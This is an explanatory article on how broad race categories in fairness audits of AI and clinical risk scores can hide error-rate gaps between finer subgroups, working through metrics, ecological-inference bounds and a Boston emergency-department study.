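# Do broad demographic categories in AI audits hide larger performance gaps?

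## What an audit by demographic group measures

An audit of an AI system by demographic group compares how often the system errs for different groups of people. The groups are usually few and broad. In the United States, they are typically Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, and each combines populations that differ in language, migration history, income and health. A system can therefore work well for one population within a group and badly for another while the group's overall error rate looks ordinary.

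Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A nurse measures the patient's vital signs, and software uses them to estimate the chance that the patient will need a hospital bed. The patient may be Korean or Indian, but the record lists race only as "Asian". The hospital later checks the software and finds that it misses about the same share of Asian patients who needed a bed as of White ones. That result is reassuring about Asian patients as a whole, but the software could still miss Korean patients twice as often as Indian ones, and the hospital couldn't tell from its records. Differences within a broad category can matter in medicine. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients, though American hospitals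 typically record both groups under the same category.

### Scores, groups and audits

The number in this example is a risk score, which ranks people by their chance of an outcome. Some risk scores are little more than a weighted sum of vital signs and age, while others come from models trained on many thousands of past visits.

A coarse group is a broad demographic category that pools several populations, such as "Asian." A granular group is a finer category within it, such as "Korean." Which coarse group a granular group belongs to is partly a matter of convention. Movva and colleagues followed a hospital database's own coding and census guidelines, and so placed Brazilian patients under White and Cape Verdean patients under Black. Masking occurs when an auditor reports results only by coarse group and this hides a real performance gap between granular groups.

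A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains the need for this with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an overall accuracy of 90 per cent, which hides its complete failure on group B.

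Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" for disaggregated evaluation. In other industries, an audit is an official examination with agreed parties and duties. It covers procedures and documents as well as outputs, so a disaggregated evaluation would be one part of it. In AI, people commonly use the word more loosely for any structured check of whether a system treats groups differently. A disaggregated evaluation needs the model's answer, the true outcome and a group label for every person in the test set. A counterfactual audit needs less, because the auditor changes only the stated or implied identity in an input, such as the name on a CV, and compares the model's answers.

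### The measures, from one table

Imagine 100 patients. The software flags everyone whose score is above some cut-off, or threshold, and the hospital later learns who needed a bed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a bed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Went home | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. Forty patients needed a bed and the software missed 10 of them, so the FNR is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 12/60, or 20 per cent. Those 12 false alarms are also 29 per cent of the 42 flagged patients, but the FPR divides them by the 60 patients who did not need a bed. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who did need a bed, here 30/42, or 71 per cent.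 The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here 40 per cent.

Both error rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it means the software misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10 per cent, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Among 894 women, the model at that threshold missed 20 of 434 malignant tumours and flagged 164 of 460 benign ones, giving an FNR of about 5 per cent and an FPR of about 36 per cent. The FPR is hard to judge without knowing how many unnecessary operations doctors will accept to treat one cancer.

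Two other measures don't need a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it. The patients in the table form 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. If the patient who needed a bed has the higher score in 1,920 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC is 0.5 if the scores can't tell the two kinds of patient apart and 1 if they separate them perfectly.

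AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (the share of people with the outcome whom the model catches, or 1 − FNR) at every possible threshold. It rises with the base rate. A model that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which would be about 0.40 among the patients in the table and 0.20 in a group where patients are half as likely to need a bed. Van Calster and colleagues recommend against AUPRC, partly because of this dependence. Movva and colleagues report it alongside the other three, so readers comparing AUPRC across groups in their results need to consider each group's base rate.

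The last measure, calibration, is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30 per cent risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91, yet the women in the sample had 23 per cent more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would have made the model useless to a surgeon without changing its AUROC, because the ranking would have stayed the same. An auditor can also check calibration within each group when there is no threshold. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that scores often have no threshold, because many go to a person who weighs them with other information.

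### Why the measures cannot all be equal

It would be convenient if a fair model were simply one with the same figures for every group. In general no such model exists. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that ties the measures together, where *p* is the base rate and PPV the positive predictive value:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

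For the table this gives (40/60) × (12/30) × (30/40) = 0.20, which matches the FPR. If only 20 people in a second group of 100 need a bed, and the FNR stays at 25 per cent and the positive predictive value at 71 per cent, the software catches 15, misses 5 and raises 6 false alarms among the 80 who go home. The FPR then has to be 7.5 per cent and cannot also be 20.

Error rates can also differ between groups when a score is calibrated by construction. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent and share a threshold of 0.50. The FPR is 26.7 per cent in the first group and 9.3 per cent in the second, while the FNR is 28.2 per cent in the first and 52.6 per cent in the second. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved more generally that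 a score can be calibrated in each group and also have the same average across groups, both for people with the outcome and for people without it, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

This algebra applies to groups of any breadth, so an auditor who splits "Asian" into populations with different base rates should expect a gap on at least one measure, even from a good model.

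### Where the categories come from

The usual American groups descend from the census and from a standard for federal agencies that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, set in 1977 and has since revised. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how that standard spread into schools, nonprofit organisations and large companies. (Federal practice treats "Hispanic" as an ethnicity that can overlap with any race. Many datasets, including the one Movva and colleagues used, list it as one more race.)

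These categories have never been stable. Those in the first census, in 1790, included "free white males", "all other free persons" and "slaves" (Mandapat, 2025, *Counting Race*). Census takers long decided which category a person belonged to, until the 1960 census began asking people themselves. Hanna and colleagues treat this as a change in what the census measured, from appearance towards affiliation. Between 2010 and 2020 the share of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 2.9 to 10.2 per cent. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to changes in how it asked the question and processed the answers (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*).

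Race is a social classification that people report differently at different times and places, and one person's records may contain several answers. Hanna and colleagues distinguish the identity a person would state freely from the race they select on a form, the race an observer would assign them, and the race they believe others see. They cite studies in which people's own answers disagreed with their medical records, and others in which people identified differently after an arrest or a change in class position.

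An auditor who finds "Asian" in a column needs to know who chose that label, but often nobody knows. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. They worked from a Florida sheriff's records and did not know how the county had classified defendants by race. When no label was recorded, some auditors use a proxy label, which they infer from information such as a surname or an address.

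Federal race data may also become scarcer. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a rule proposed in September, would restrict demographic questions on the census form. Contreras reports that the plan is to stop asking about race and ethnicity on the form in 2030. The Bureau could still ask on its smaller surveys and draw on government records, but it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without people's own answers. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes a parallel proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of roughly 50 million workers. Without those reports, auditors of hiring tools would lose a benchmark even for broad groups.

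### Auditing by race and predicting with race

Whether a model should take race as an input is a separate dispute. In medicine, it concerns "race corrections", terms in a formula that change a patient's score according to race. An auditor uses race only to sort the results by group after the model has produced its scores, whether or not race was an input. A hospital can therefore consistently exclude race from the score and still require staff to record it for audits.

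An audit by group is just as necessary for a model that never receives the group label. Kleinberg and colleagues make their risk rule blind to group membership and note that it can still be biased between groups, because the groups differ in the features the rule does use. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that adding the label does not improve the best possible model if the other features already contain all the information that group membership provides about the outcome. Otherwise, a model with the label can predict better. Error rates may differ between groups in either case.

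Adding finer labels to the model would not remove the gaps either. Movva and colleagues point out that a separate constant for each granular group shifts every score in that group together. The order of patients within the group doesn't change, so its AUROC and AUPRC stay the same.

### The inference from the clinic to other systems

Movva and colleagues studied clinical risk scores in one emergency department. Their result reaches hiring tools, face recognition, speech recognition and language models only through an argument by analogy, which has three premises:

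1. The performance of risk scores varies inside coarse groups, and by enough to matter next to the variation between them.
2. Audits of other AI systems report their results by groups that are about as coarse.
3. The causes of the variation in the clinic are present in those other systems too.

If all three hold, audits of those systems are probably masking gaps of their own, though the argument does not say how large.

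The evidence that performance often varies more within broad groups than between them comes from 418,000 visits to a single Boston hospital. Hanna and colleagues observe that the data they have usually limits fairness researchers to census categories or similar official schemes. One exception is Gender Shades, a well-known study of face analysis, whose researchers sorted faces by skin tone because they considered race labels too unstable.

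The third premise is the hardest to establish. Movva and colleagues found that granular groups differed in how common the outcomes were, in the conditions patients arrived with, and in how strongly the same feature predicted the same outcome. Some of these differences have parallels in speech recognition. Korean and Indian speakers of English have different accents, so a speech recogniser receives different inputs from them, as the risk score did from its patients. But differences in how common an illness is, a major cause of the gaps in the hospital, have no direct counterpart in a system that transcribes words. Movva and colleagues suggest that their finding has implications for many other settings in which researchers use coarse categories, but they didn't test any of them. The premise needs separate evidence for each kind of system, since it could hold for hiring systems but not for those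 that analyse faces.

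## How an average over a broad group hides a gap

A broad group's error rate is an average of the error rates of the narrower groups inside it, so it can hide gaps between them. The arithmetic is the same for a risk score, a hiring tool and a speech recogniser, and an auditor can work through most of it on paper before anyone collects more detailed demographic labels.

### The weighted average

Suppose 1,000 Asian patients needed a hospital bed. Nine hundred of them belong to one granular group, and the software misses 20 per cent of these, or 180 people. The other 100 belong to a smaller granular group, and the software misses half of them, or 50. It misses 230 of the 1,000, so the FNR for Asian patients is 23 per cent. If the FNR for White patients is 22 per cent, an auditor who compares only the two coarse groups finds a gap of one percentage point and does not see the 30-point gap between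 the two granular groups.

In general, if a coarse group has *k* granular groups with error rates *r* and shares *w* that add up to 1, its own rate *m* is

$$m = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

The weight *w* depends on the measure. For the FNR, it is the granular group's share of the people with the outcome, because the software can miss only them. For the FPR, it is the group's share of the people without the outcome, and for the positive predictive value, its share of the people the software flagged. A granular group can therefore have a large weight in one coarse rate and a very small weight in another. Movva and colleagues found that Brazilian patients were admitted to hospital less often than White patients as a whole, so they have less weight in the White FNR than in the White FPR. Their weight is small in both, because they made only 1,466 (0.6 per cent) of the 244,093 visits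 that the hospital coded as White. If the software missed every Brazilian patient who needed admission, the White FNR would rise by less than 0.6 of a percentage point.

With two granular groups, the coarse rate differs from the larger group's rate by the smaller group's share times the gap between the two groups' rates. In the example, that is 10 per cent of 30 points, or 3 points. An auditor who treats a 2-point shift in a coarse rate as too small to matter is therefore also accepting a gap of up to 20 points for a granular group with a 10 per cent share, or up to 50 points for one with a 4 per cent share. Korean patients made about 4 per cent of the Asian visits in the Boston data (774 of 18,321).

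### Errors in opposite directions

A badly served minority raises the coarse error rate a little, but a granular group that does better than average can offset that increase. If 500 Asian patients have an FNR of 8 per cent and another 500 have an FNR of 36 per cent, the coarse Asian rate is 22 per cent, the same as the White rate in the example. The auditor finds no gap between the coarse groups, although half the Asian patients face more than four times the error rate of the other half.

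Calibration can fail in the same way. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example in which 50 men and 50 women each receive a predicted risk of either 80 or 20 per cent. The error rates in the last two rows follow from the paper's figures if a doctor treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent.

| | Men | Women | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
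| People given a risk of 80% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Their actual risk | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| People given a risk of 20% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Their actual risk | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| FNR | 50% | 14% | 20% |
| FPR | 14% | 50% | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated across all 100 people, but both of its predictions are too high for men and too low for women. It also misses half of the men who have the outcome. This hardly shows in the overall FNR because men, though half of the group, account for only 8 of the 50 outcomes (16 per cent).

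### What a coarse rate rules out

An auditor who has only the coarse rate still knows something about the granular groups. Political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name of ecological inference. In the example that Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) use in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, the known figures are a precinct's vote for Donald Trump and the proportion of its voters who are Black, and the unknown is how the Black voters voted. Duncan and Davis published the limits that such totals imply in 1953. For a coarse error rate *m* and a granular group with share *w*, the granular rate *r* must satisfy

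$$\max\left(0, \frac{m-1+w}{w}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{m}{w}\right)$$

The upper limit comes from supposing that every error fell on the one granular group. The software missed 230 of the 1,000 Asian patients. If all 230 belonged to a granular group of 400, that group's FNR would be 230/400, or 57.5 per cent, and it cannot be higher. A granular group of 100 has no such protection, because all 100 could be among the 230. The lower limit comes from supposing that as many errors as possible fell on everyone else. When *m* is 23 per cent, the limits are:

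| Granular group's share | Lowest possible FNR | Highest possible FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 57.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38.3% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 25.6% |

If a granular group has a 10 per cent share, the coarse rate doesn't rule out any value for that group's FNR. The upper limit rules out values only when the share is larger than *m*, and the lower limit only when it is larger than 1 − *m*. The coarse rate is therefore most informative about the largest granular group and least informative about the small ones. A lower coarse rate also lowers the upper limit. If the coarse FNR were 2 per cent, a granular group with a 10 per cent share could have an FNR of at most 20 per cent, and one with a 40 per cent share at most 5 per cent. To apply the formula, the auditor needs the granular group's share of the people with the outcome, which may differ from its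 share of all patients.

Without finer labels, researchers often narrow these limits by adding an assumption. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives similar limits for the difference between two groups' averages and finds that they are already as tight as possible without additional information. Jiang and colleagues compare many precincts with different racial mixes and assume that each group's average vote changes in a straight line as the mix changes. They tested this on 459 datasets for which they knew the truth. Among the real datasets that met their rules for using the method, it cut the width of the Duncan–Davis limits by about 45 per cent on average and still captured the true figure more than 97 per cent of the time. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) lists other work that narrows the limits with assumptions about how the mix affects behaviour.

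An auditor could try the same with coarse error rates from many hospitals whose Asian patients differ in origin. The auditor would have to make an assumption about how the error rate for Korean patients varies between hospitals, and the data could not fully test it. The method cannot be used with a single coarse rate from one hospital.

### Why splitting groups cannot shrink the largest gap

Audits often report the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. The highest coarse rate is an average, so at least one granular group inside that coarse group has a rate as high or higher. By the same reasoning, at least one granular group inside the coarse group with the lowest rate has a rate as low or lower. Therefore

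$$\max r - \min r \;\ge\; \max m - \min m$$

where *r* runs over all the granular groups and *m* over all the coarse ones. The two sides can be equal only if the coarse groups at the top and bottom have no variation inside them.

In the running example, the coarse rates are 23 and 22 per cent. Suppose the White patients also divide into two equal halves, with FNRs of 18 and 26 per cent. The largest gap then rises from 1 point between the coarse groups to 32 points between the the granular groups with rates of 18 and 50 per cent. Some increase was certain once any granular rate differed from the average of its coarse group. When an auditor reports that finer groups showed a larger gap in an error rate, only the size of the increase is therefore informative. Here, the gap could have risen to just 2 points instead of 32. Chance also inflates the measured gap when groups are small. In a simulation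 in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), measured disparities rose with the number of groups even when true performance was equal.

The inequality holds for the largest gap but not for every measure of spread. Two coarse groups with error rates of 20 and 40 per cent have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the second group divides into three granular groups that each have a rate of 40 per cent, the standard deviation across the four resulting groups is 8.7 points. The spread is smaller, even though the model has not changed, because more of the groups have the same error rate.

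### Why AUROC behaves differently

All of this applies only to measures whose value for a whole population is a weighted average of their values in its parts. Statisticians call such measures collapsible, and some familiar measures, such as the odds ratio, are not. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) describes a drug whose effect, as an odds ratio, is 0.166 in men and 0.167 in women but 0.26 in men and women together, which cannot be a weighted average of the first two numbers.

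AUROC is not collapsible either, because it compares pairs of people, one with the outcome and one without, and in a coarse group the two often come from different granular groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write the pooled value as a sum over every combination:

$$AUROC = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p_a \, n_b \, AUROC(a,b)$$

Here *p* is a granular group's share of the people with the outcome, and *n* is its share of the people without the outcome. AUROC(*a*,*b*) is the chance that a person from group *a* with the outcome scores higher than a person from group *b* without it. When *a* and *b* are the same, this is the granular group's own AUROC. The remaining terms cover pairs of people from different groups, which no granular group's AUROC includes.

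Those mixed pairs can easily be the majority. Movva and colleagues divide Asian patients into five groups, one of them for people who reported only "Asian". If the outcome were equally common in all five, visit counts imply that two thirds of the pairs used to compute the Asian AUROC would combine patients from different groups, and about 0.2 per cent would consist of two Korean patients.

The pooled AUROC can be lower than that of every granular group. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a case in which a score ranks people perfectly within each group but puts the groups on different scales. Suppose people without the outcome score 4 in one group and 8 in the other, while people with it score 5 and 9. Each group has an AUROC of 1, but people with the outcome in the low-scoring group always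 score below people without it in the high-scoring group. If the groups are equally large and half the people in each have the outcome, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, and with four such groups it is 0.625.

The pooled AUROC can also be higher than the AUROC in every smaller group. In an example with two groups of 100 people, 90 people in the first group and 10 in the second have the outcome. A score that is random within each group but always higher in the first has an AUROC of 0.5 in both. Pooling the groups gives 10,000 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. In 8,100 of these pairs, the person with the outcome is in the first group and the other person is in the second, and the score ranks all of them correctly. It ranks half of the 1,800 same-group pairs correctly and the remaining 100 pairs incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though the score carries no information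 beyond group membership.

*Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* (2026) tests a model of high blood pressure on a Chilean health survey and finds an AUROC of 0.890 overall, but 0.760, 0.742 and 0.746 in three age bands. Age strongly predicts high blood pressure, so it is relatively easy to tell an older person who has it from a younger person who doesn't. Comparisons within an age band leave out those easy pairs, so AUROC would be expected to fall even for a sound model. An auditor would be mistaken to read the fall as a hidden failure in all three bands.

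Splitting can therefore shrink the largest gap in AUROC. Suppose one coarse group consists of the two random-score groups, which have a pooled AUROC of 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.50 each, and another coarse group has an AUROC of 0.60 with no variation inside it. The coarse gap is 0.30. After the split, the largest gap is 0.10, and the group that looked worse has the higher AUROC. AUPRC does not follow the averaging rule either, because the same recall corresponds to different thresholds in different groups. Splitting is thus not guaranteed to produce a larger gap in either ranking measure, as it is for the FNR and FPR.

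Whether the mixed pairs belong in an audit depends on how people use the score. If a hospital ranks all its patients on one list, each patient competes with everyone else on it. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data to give safer defendants higher scores. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants, which suggests a small advantage for Black defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a White defendant who did, the Black defendant scored as safer only 60 per cent of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81 per cent.

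In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in PREVENT, a score for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Its AUROC was 0.772 among Black patients, 0.773 among White patients and 0.785 among Asian patients. When the researchers counted every pair in which at least one person belonged to a given group, the values for Black and White patients rose to about 0.79, while the value for Asian patients fell to 0.710. So AUROCs that are nearly equal across coarse groups can hide a difference in how the score ranks people against the rest of the population. The same could be true of Korean patients within the Asian group, and a separate AUROC for each granular group would not reveal it.

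Mixed pairs can also reverse a comparison between two models. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 35 methods for estimating when a language model's answer is wrong, using four sets of questions in place of groups of people. On held-out data, they checked 239 pairs of methods in which one beat the other on all four sets. In 66 of these pairs, the loser came out ahead for some mixture of the sets, though some reversals depended on how the researchers marked answers as correct. All 66 reversals disappeared after they rescaled each method's scores to have the same distribution in every set, but rescaling can also discard real differences in risk between groups. They also compared four methods for detecting an image classifier's mistakes, testing each of the six pairs at three levels of image damage. In 15 of these 18 comparisons, one method won on each of four kinds of damage, and on held-out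 images it also won on every mixture of the four. Reversals are therefore possible, but an auditor can't assume that a particular pair of models has one.

### Variation between groups and within them

For error rates, an auditor with granular results can say exactly how much of the variation the coarse results missed. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between coarse groups} + \text{average variance within them}$$

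Every term weights a group by its share of the relevant people. The earlier example had 1,000 Asian patients, in groups with FNRs of 20 and 50 per cent. If we add 1,000 White patients, all in groups with an FNR of 22 per cent, the coarse rates are 23 per cent for Asian patients and 22 per cent for White patients. Each is half a point from the overall rate of 22.5 per cent, so the variance between the coarse groups is 0.25. The variance within the Asian group is 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27², or 81, and the variance within the White group is zero, so the average is 40.5. The total variance is 40.75, and more than 99 per cent of it comes from differences within the coarse groups.

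*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) applies the same law to a model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is about each person. The variance in loss between coarse groups can never exceed the variance between individuals, and it can be zero even when the model fails some people completely. In the paper's example, auditors record people's colour and height but not whether they wear a hat. The model is wrong about everyone with a hat, but its average loss is the same for every combination of colour and height, so an audit by those two attributes would find no gap.

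Because this split weights each group by its share of patients, it can miss large gaps that affect small groups. If 1 per cent of a coarse group has an FNR 30 points above everyone else's, the standard deviation inside the coarse group is only 3 points. Movva and colleagues avoid this by counting every group equally. They measure variation between the four coarse groups as the standard deviation across them. To measure variation within the coarse groups, they calculate the standard deviation across the granular groups in each one and average the four results. With equal weights, the Asian groups in the example, with rates of 20 and 50 per cent, have a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 9 when each group is weighted by its share.

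Equal weights are better for measuring how much a typical group's rate differs from the others, while questions about a typical patient call for weights by share. With equal weights, the two figures from Movva and colleagues, for variation within and between coarse groups, do not add up to the total variation. Either figure could have been larger. If every granular group had matched its coarse average, the variation within coarse groups would have been zero, however far apart the coarse groups were.

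### When a coarse rate hides little

Masking is small when the granular groups inside each coarse group have similar error rates. It is also limited when the coarse error rate is very low and the granular groups are fairly large, because there are too few errors to produce a high rate in any one of them. Masking can still be large when one granular group dominates the coarse group. Patients who reported only "White" made 92 per cent of the White visits in Boston, so the White error rate describes them well, but it is almost no guide to the error rate for the Brazilian or Portuguese patients in the same category.

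An auditor can check in the coarse report whether the broad group's error rate is low, and can often estimate each subgroup's share of the broad group from a census or survey. It is harder to establish whether the subgroups' error rates are similar. For small subgroups, this usually requires finer demographic labels for at least a sample of the people in the test set.

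## What clinical risk scores showed when broad race groups were split

Few hospital datasets contain the finer labels needed to reveal performance gaps hidden within broad race groups. Movva and colleagues found such labels in MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients could register under a broad category or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese", so the researchers could test the same risk scores on the same visits at both levels of detail.

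### The Boston study

The 418,000 visits come from 201,000 people. About 390,000 of the visits belong to the four coarse groups, which Movva and colleagues divided into 26 granular groups: 5 Asian, 4 Black, 6 White and 11 Hispanic. Four of the 26 consist of patients who gave only the broad answer. These patients account for 92 per cent of White visits, 83 per cent of Black visits, 39 per cent of Asian visits and 9 per cent of Hispanic visits. The researchers found no clear link between giving a specific answer and the year, the patient's insurance or how the patient arrived, and they could not establish why so many people gave only the broad answer. Some may not identify with a narrower group, while others may not have found theirs on the form or known that they could choose one.

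The scores predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45 per cent of visits); a "critical" outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6 per cent); and a return within 72 hours of going home (about 3 per cent). For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features. Its 64 features included age, vital signs, past hospital visits, existing illnesses and the urgency rating a nurse gives on arrival. They also tested two published scores, NEWS and CART, which are simple sums based on vital signs and age.

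To estimate uncertainty in the trained models, the researchers shuffled the data 1,000 times, each time training on 30 per cent of patients and testing on the other 70 per cent. For NEWS and CART, which needed no training, they drew 1,000 random samples with replacement. They then compared each granular group with the coarse group that contained it. The 26 groups, three outcomes and four metrics gave 312 comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, so the researchers multiplied every p-value by 312, a strict safeguard called the Bonferroni correction.

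### The gaps inside the broad groups

The table below gives the results for the trained models. Each cell shows the number of outcomes, out of three, for which at least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group.

| | AUPRC | AUROC | FPR | FNR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 12 |
| Black | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
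| White | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 34 of 48 |

In 34 of 48 combinations, the figure for the broad group was inaccurate for at least one of its subgroups. The FPR varied between subgroups in every case and AUROC in only half, partly because of differences in statistical power. For return visits, 97 per cent of the sample counts towards the FPR and only 3 per cent towards the FNR. The 14 non-significant combinations are therefore weak evidence that the subgroups are equal, especially for Asian patients, who made the fewest visits.

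The pattern held across different kinds of models. When the researchers replaced the regression with XGBoost, a more flexible method built from decision trees, 28 of the 48 combinations were significant, compared with 22 for NEWS and 32 for CART. NEWS and the trained models also tended to do well and badly for the same groups. Across the 26 groups, their AUPRCs correlated at 0.93 for admission and 0.89 for critical outcomes. The correlation was only 0.56 for return visits, but NEWS predicted those poorly in every group.

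AUPRC was significantly lower for Brazilian patients than for White patients overall on all three outcomes. Among Asian patients, the Korean and Southeast Asian groups were often outliers. For the admission model, AUPRC was also lower for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, but higher for Salvadoran patients.

Movva and colleagues compared variation within coarse groups to variation between them, using the unweighted standard deviations described earlier. In 9 of the 12 combinations of three outcomes and four metrics, the average variation within coarse groups was larger than the variation between them, sometimes more than twice as large. This is the study's best-known result, but it is less certain than the finding that variation within coarse groups exists.

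### Why performance differed

The researchers correlated group size with performance to test whether the models did worse for small groups because the training data included too few of those patients. Size did not correlate significantly with any of the four metrics for admission or critical outcomes, but it did with AUPRC and FPR for return visits. With only 26 groups, a correlation below about 0.4 would not be significant, so the test would miss a modest relationship. However, the models reached their best performance with about 30 per cent of the data, so a general shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation.

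Differences in base rates explain much more. Across the 26 groups, AUPRC, FPR and FNR all correlated significantly with how common the outcome was (0.56 to 0.88). Many of the groups with unusual performance, including Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients, also had unusual outcome rates. Among Brazilian patients, who had a low admission rate, the model missed more of those who needed admission and raised fewer false alarms.

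Movva and colleagues interpret this as the model underpredicting Brazilian patients' risk. The error rates alone don't establish underprediction or a fault in the model, because a lower base rate can produce the same pattern even when the score is well calibrated.

AUROC had no correlation with base rates, but it may have varied because the groups arrived with different illnesses. The researchers compared how often 5,755 diagnostic codes appeared in each granular group and in the rest of its coarse group. Compared with other Asian patients, Indian patients had 2.9 times the rate of hypothyroidism, and Korean patients had 3.5 times the rate of alcohol abuse. Accidental heroin poisoning was 12 times as common among Puerto Rican patients as among other Hispanic patients. For Cape Verdean patients, the five most overrepresented codes all concerned pregnancy or childbirth. That suggests some of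 the differences reflect the age and sex of the people who came to this hospital, which the comparison did not adjust for.

The researchers also tested whether the same feature implied the same risk in different granular groups. Within each coarse group, they fitted one regression that gave every granular group its own constant and another that also gave every granular group its own weight for each feature. They then used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the extra weights improved the fit by more than chance would. The extra weights significantly improved the fit for admission and critical outcomes in all four coarse groups (p < 0.000001 in each). For return visits, they did so in three of the four, but not among Asian patients (p = 0.13).

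Those tiny p-values probably overstate the evidence. At the average rate, the 779 visits by Cuban patients would include about 47 critical outcomes, and the second regression would use them to estimate up to 64 separate weights. With so few outcomes per weight, the usual version of this test tends to produce p-values that are too small.

A second set of tests, which varied one feature's weight at a time, is less exposed to this problem. For critical outcomes, it counted the features whose weight differed between the granular groups within each coarse group, and found 2 for White patients, 7 for Black patients, 8 for Hispanic patients and 9 for Asian patients. The weight of the nurse's urgency rating differed within three coarse groups, though it should be the same everywhere if nurses consistently rate patients by their risk of deteriorating. For admission, the rating's weight did not vary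 significantly within any coarse group, but the weight of the number of hospital visits in the past year did vary among White, Black and Hispanic patients. Past visits may reflect access to care as well as illness, so their relationship to admission could differ between populations.

None of these tests measures how much each cause contributes to a particular performance gap. A hospital would need to know this to decide what to change, because a lower threshold might help with one cause but not another.

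### Problems with the comparison

The confidence intervals for the trained models are too narrow. Each test set contains 70 per cent of the same pool of patients, so any two test sets share about 70 per cent of their members, and their results vary less than those from separate samples would. For a simple rate such as the FPR, sampling without replacement in this way implies intervals about two-thirds as wide as they should be, leaving aside the variation from retraining the model. With wider intervals, a difference that only just reached a corrected p-value of 0.001 would no longer be significant. It is unclear how many of the 34 significant combinations are that close to the threshold, but most would probably remain significant.

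Small groups also inflate the spread within coarse groups. At the average rate, the 774 Korean visits would include about 23 returns within 72 hours, so one extra miss would raise the FNR by more than 4 percentage points. To account for this, Movva and colleagues shrank the four coarse groups to about 15 per cent of their size, so that the average coarse group had as many patients as the average granular one, and recalculated the spread between coarse groups. The intervals widened, but the spread within coarse groups was still larger for the same 9 pairs.

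That check only partly solves the problem, because a few very large groups raise the average size of a granular group. After shrinking, the White group would still have about 37,600 visits and the Asian group about 2,800, while half of the 26 granular groups have fewer than 1,600. Based on the visit counts, chance would still add roughly three times as much variance to a typical granular result as to a typical shrunken coarse one. Subtracting the expected noise from both spreads would be a more direct test. Without that correction, the count of 9 out of 12 is based only on point estimates and is biased toward a larger spread within groups.

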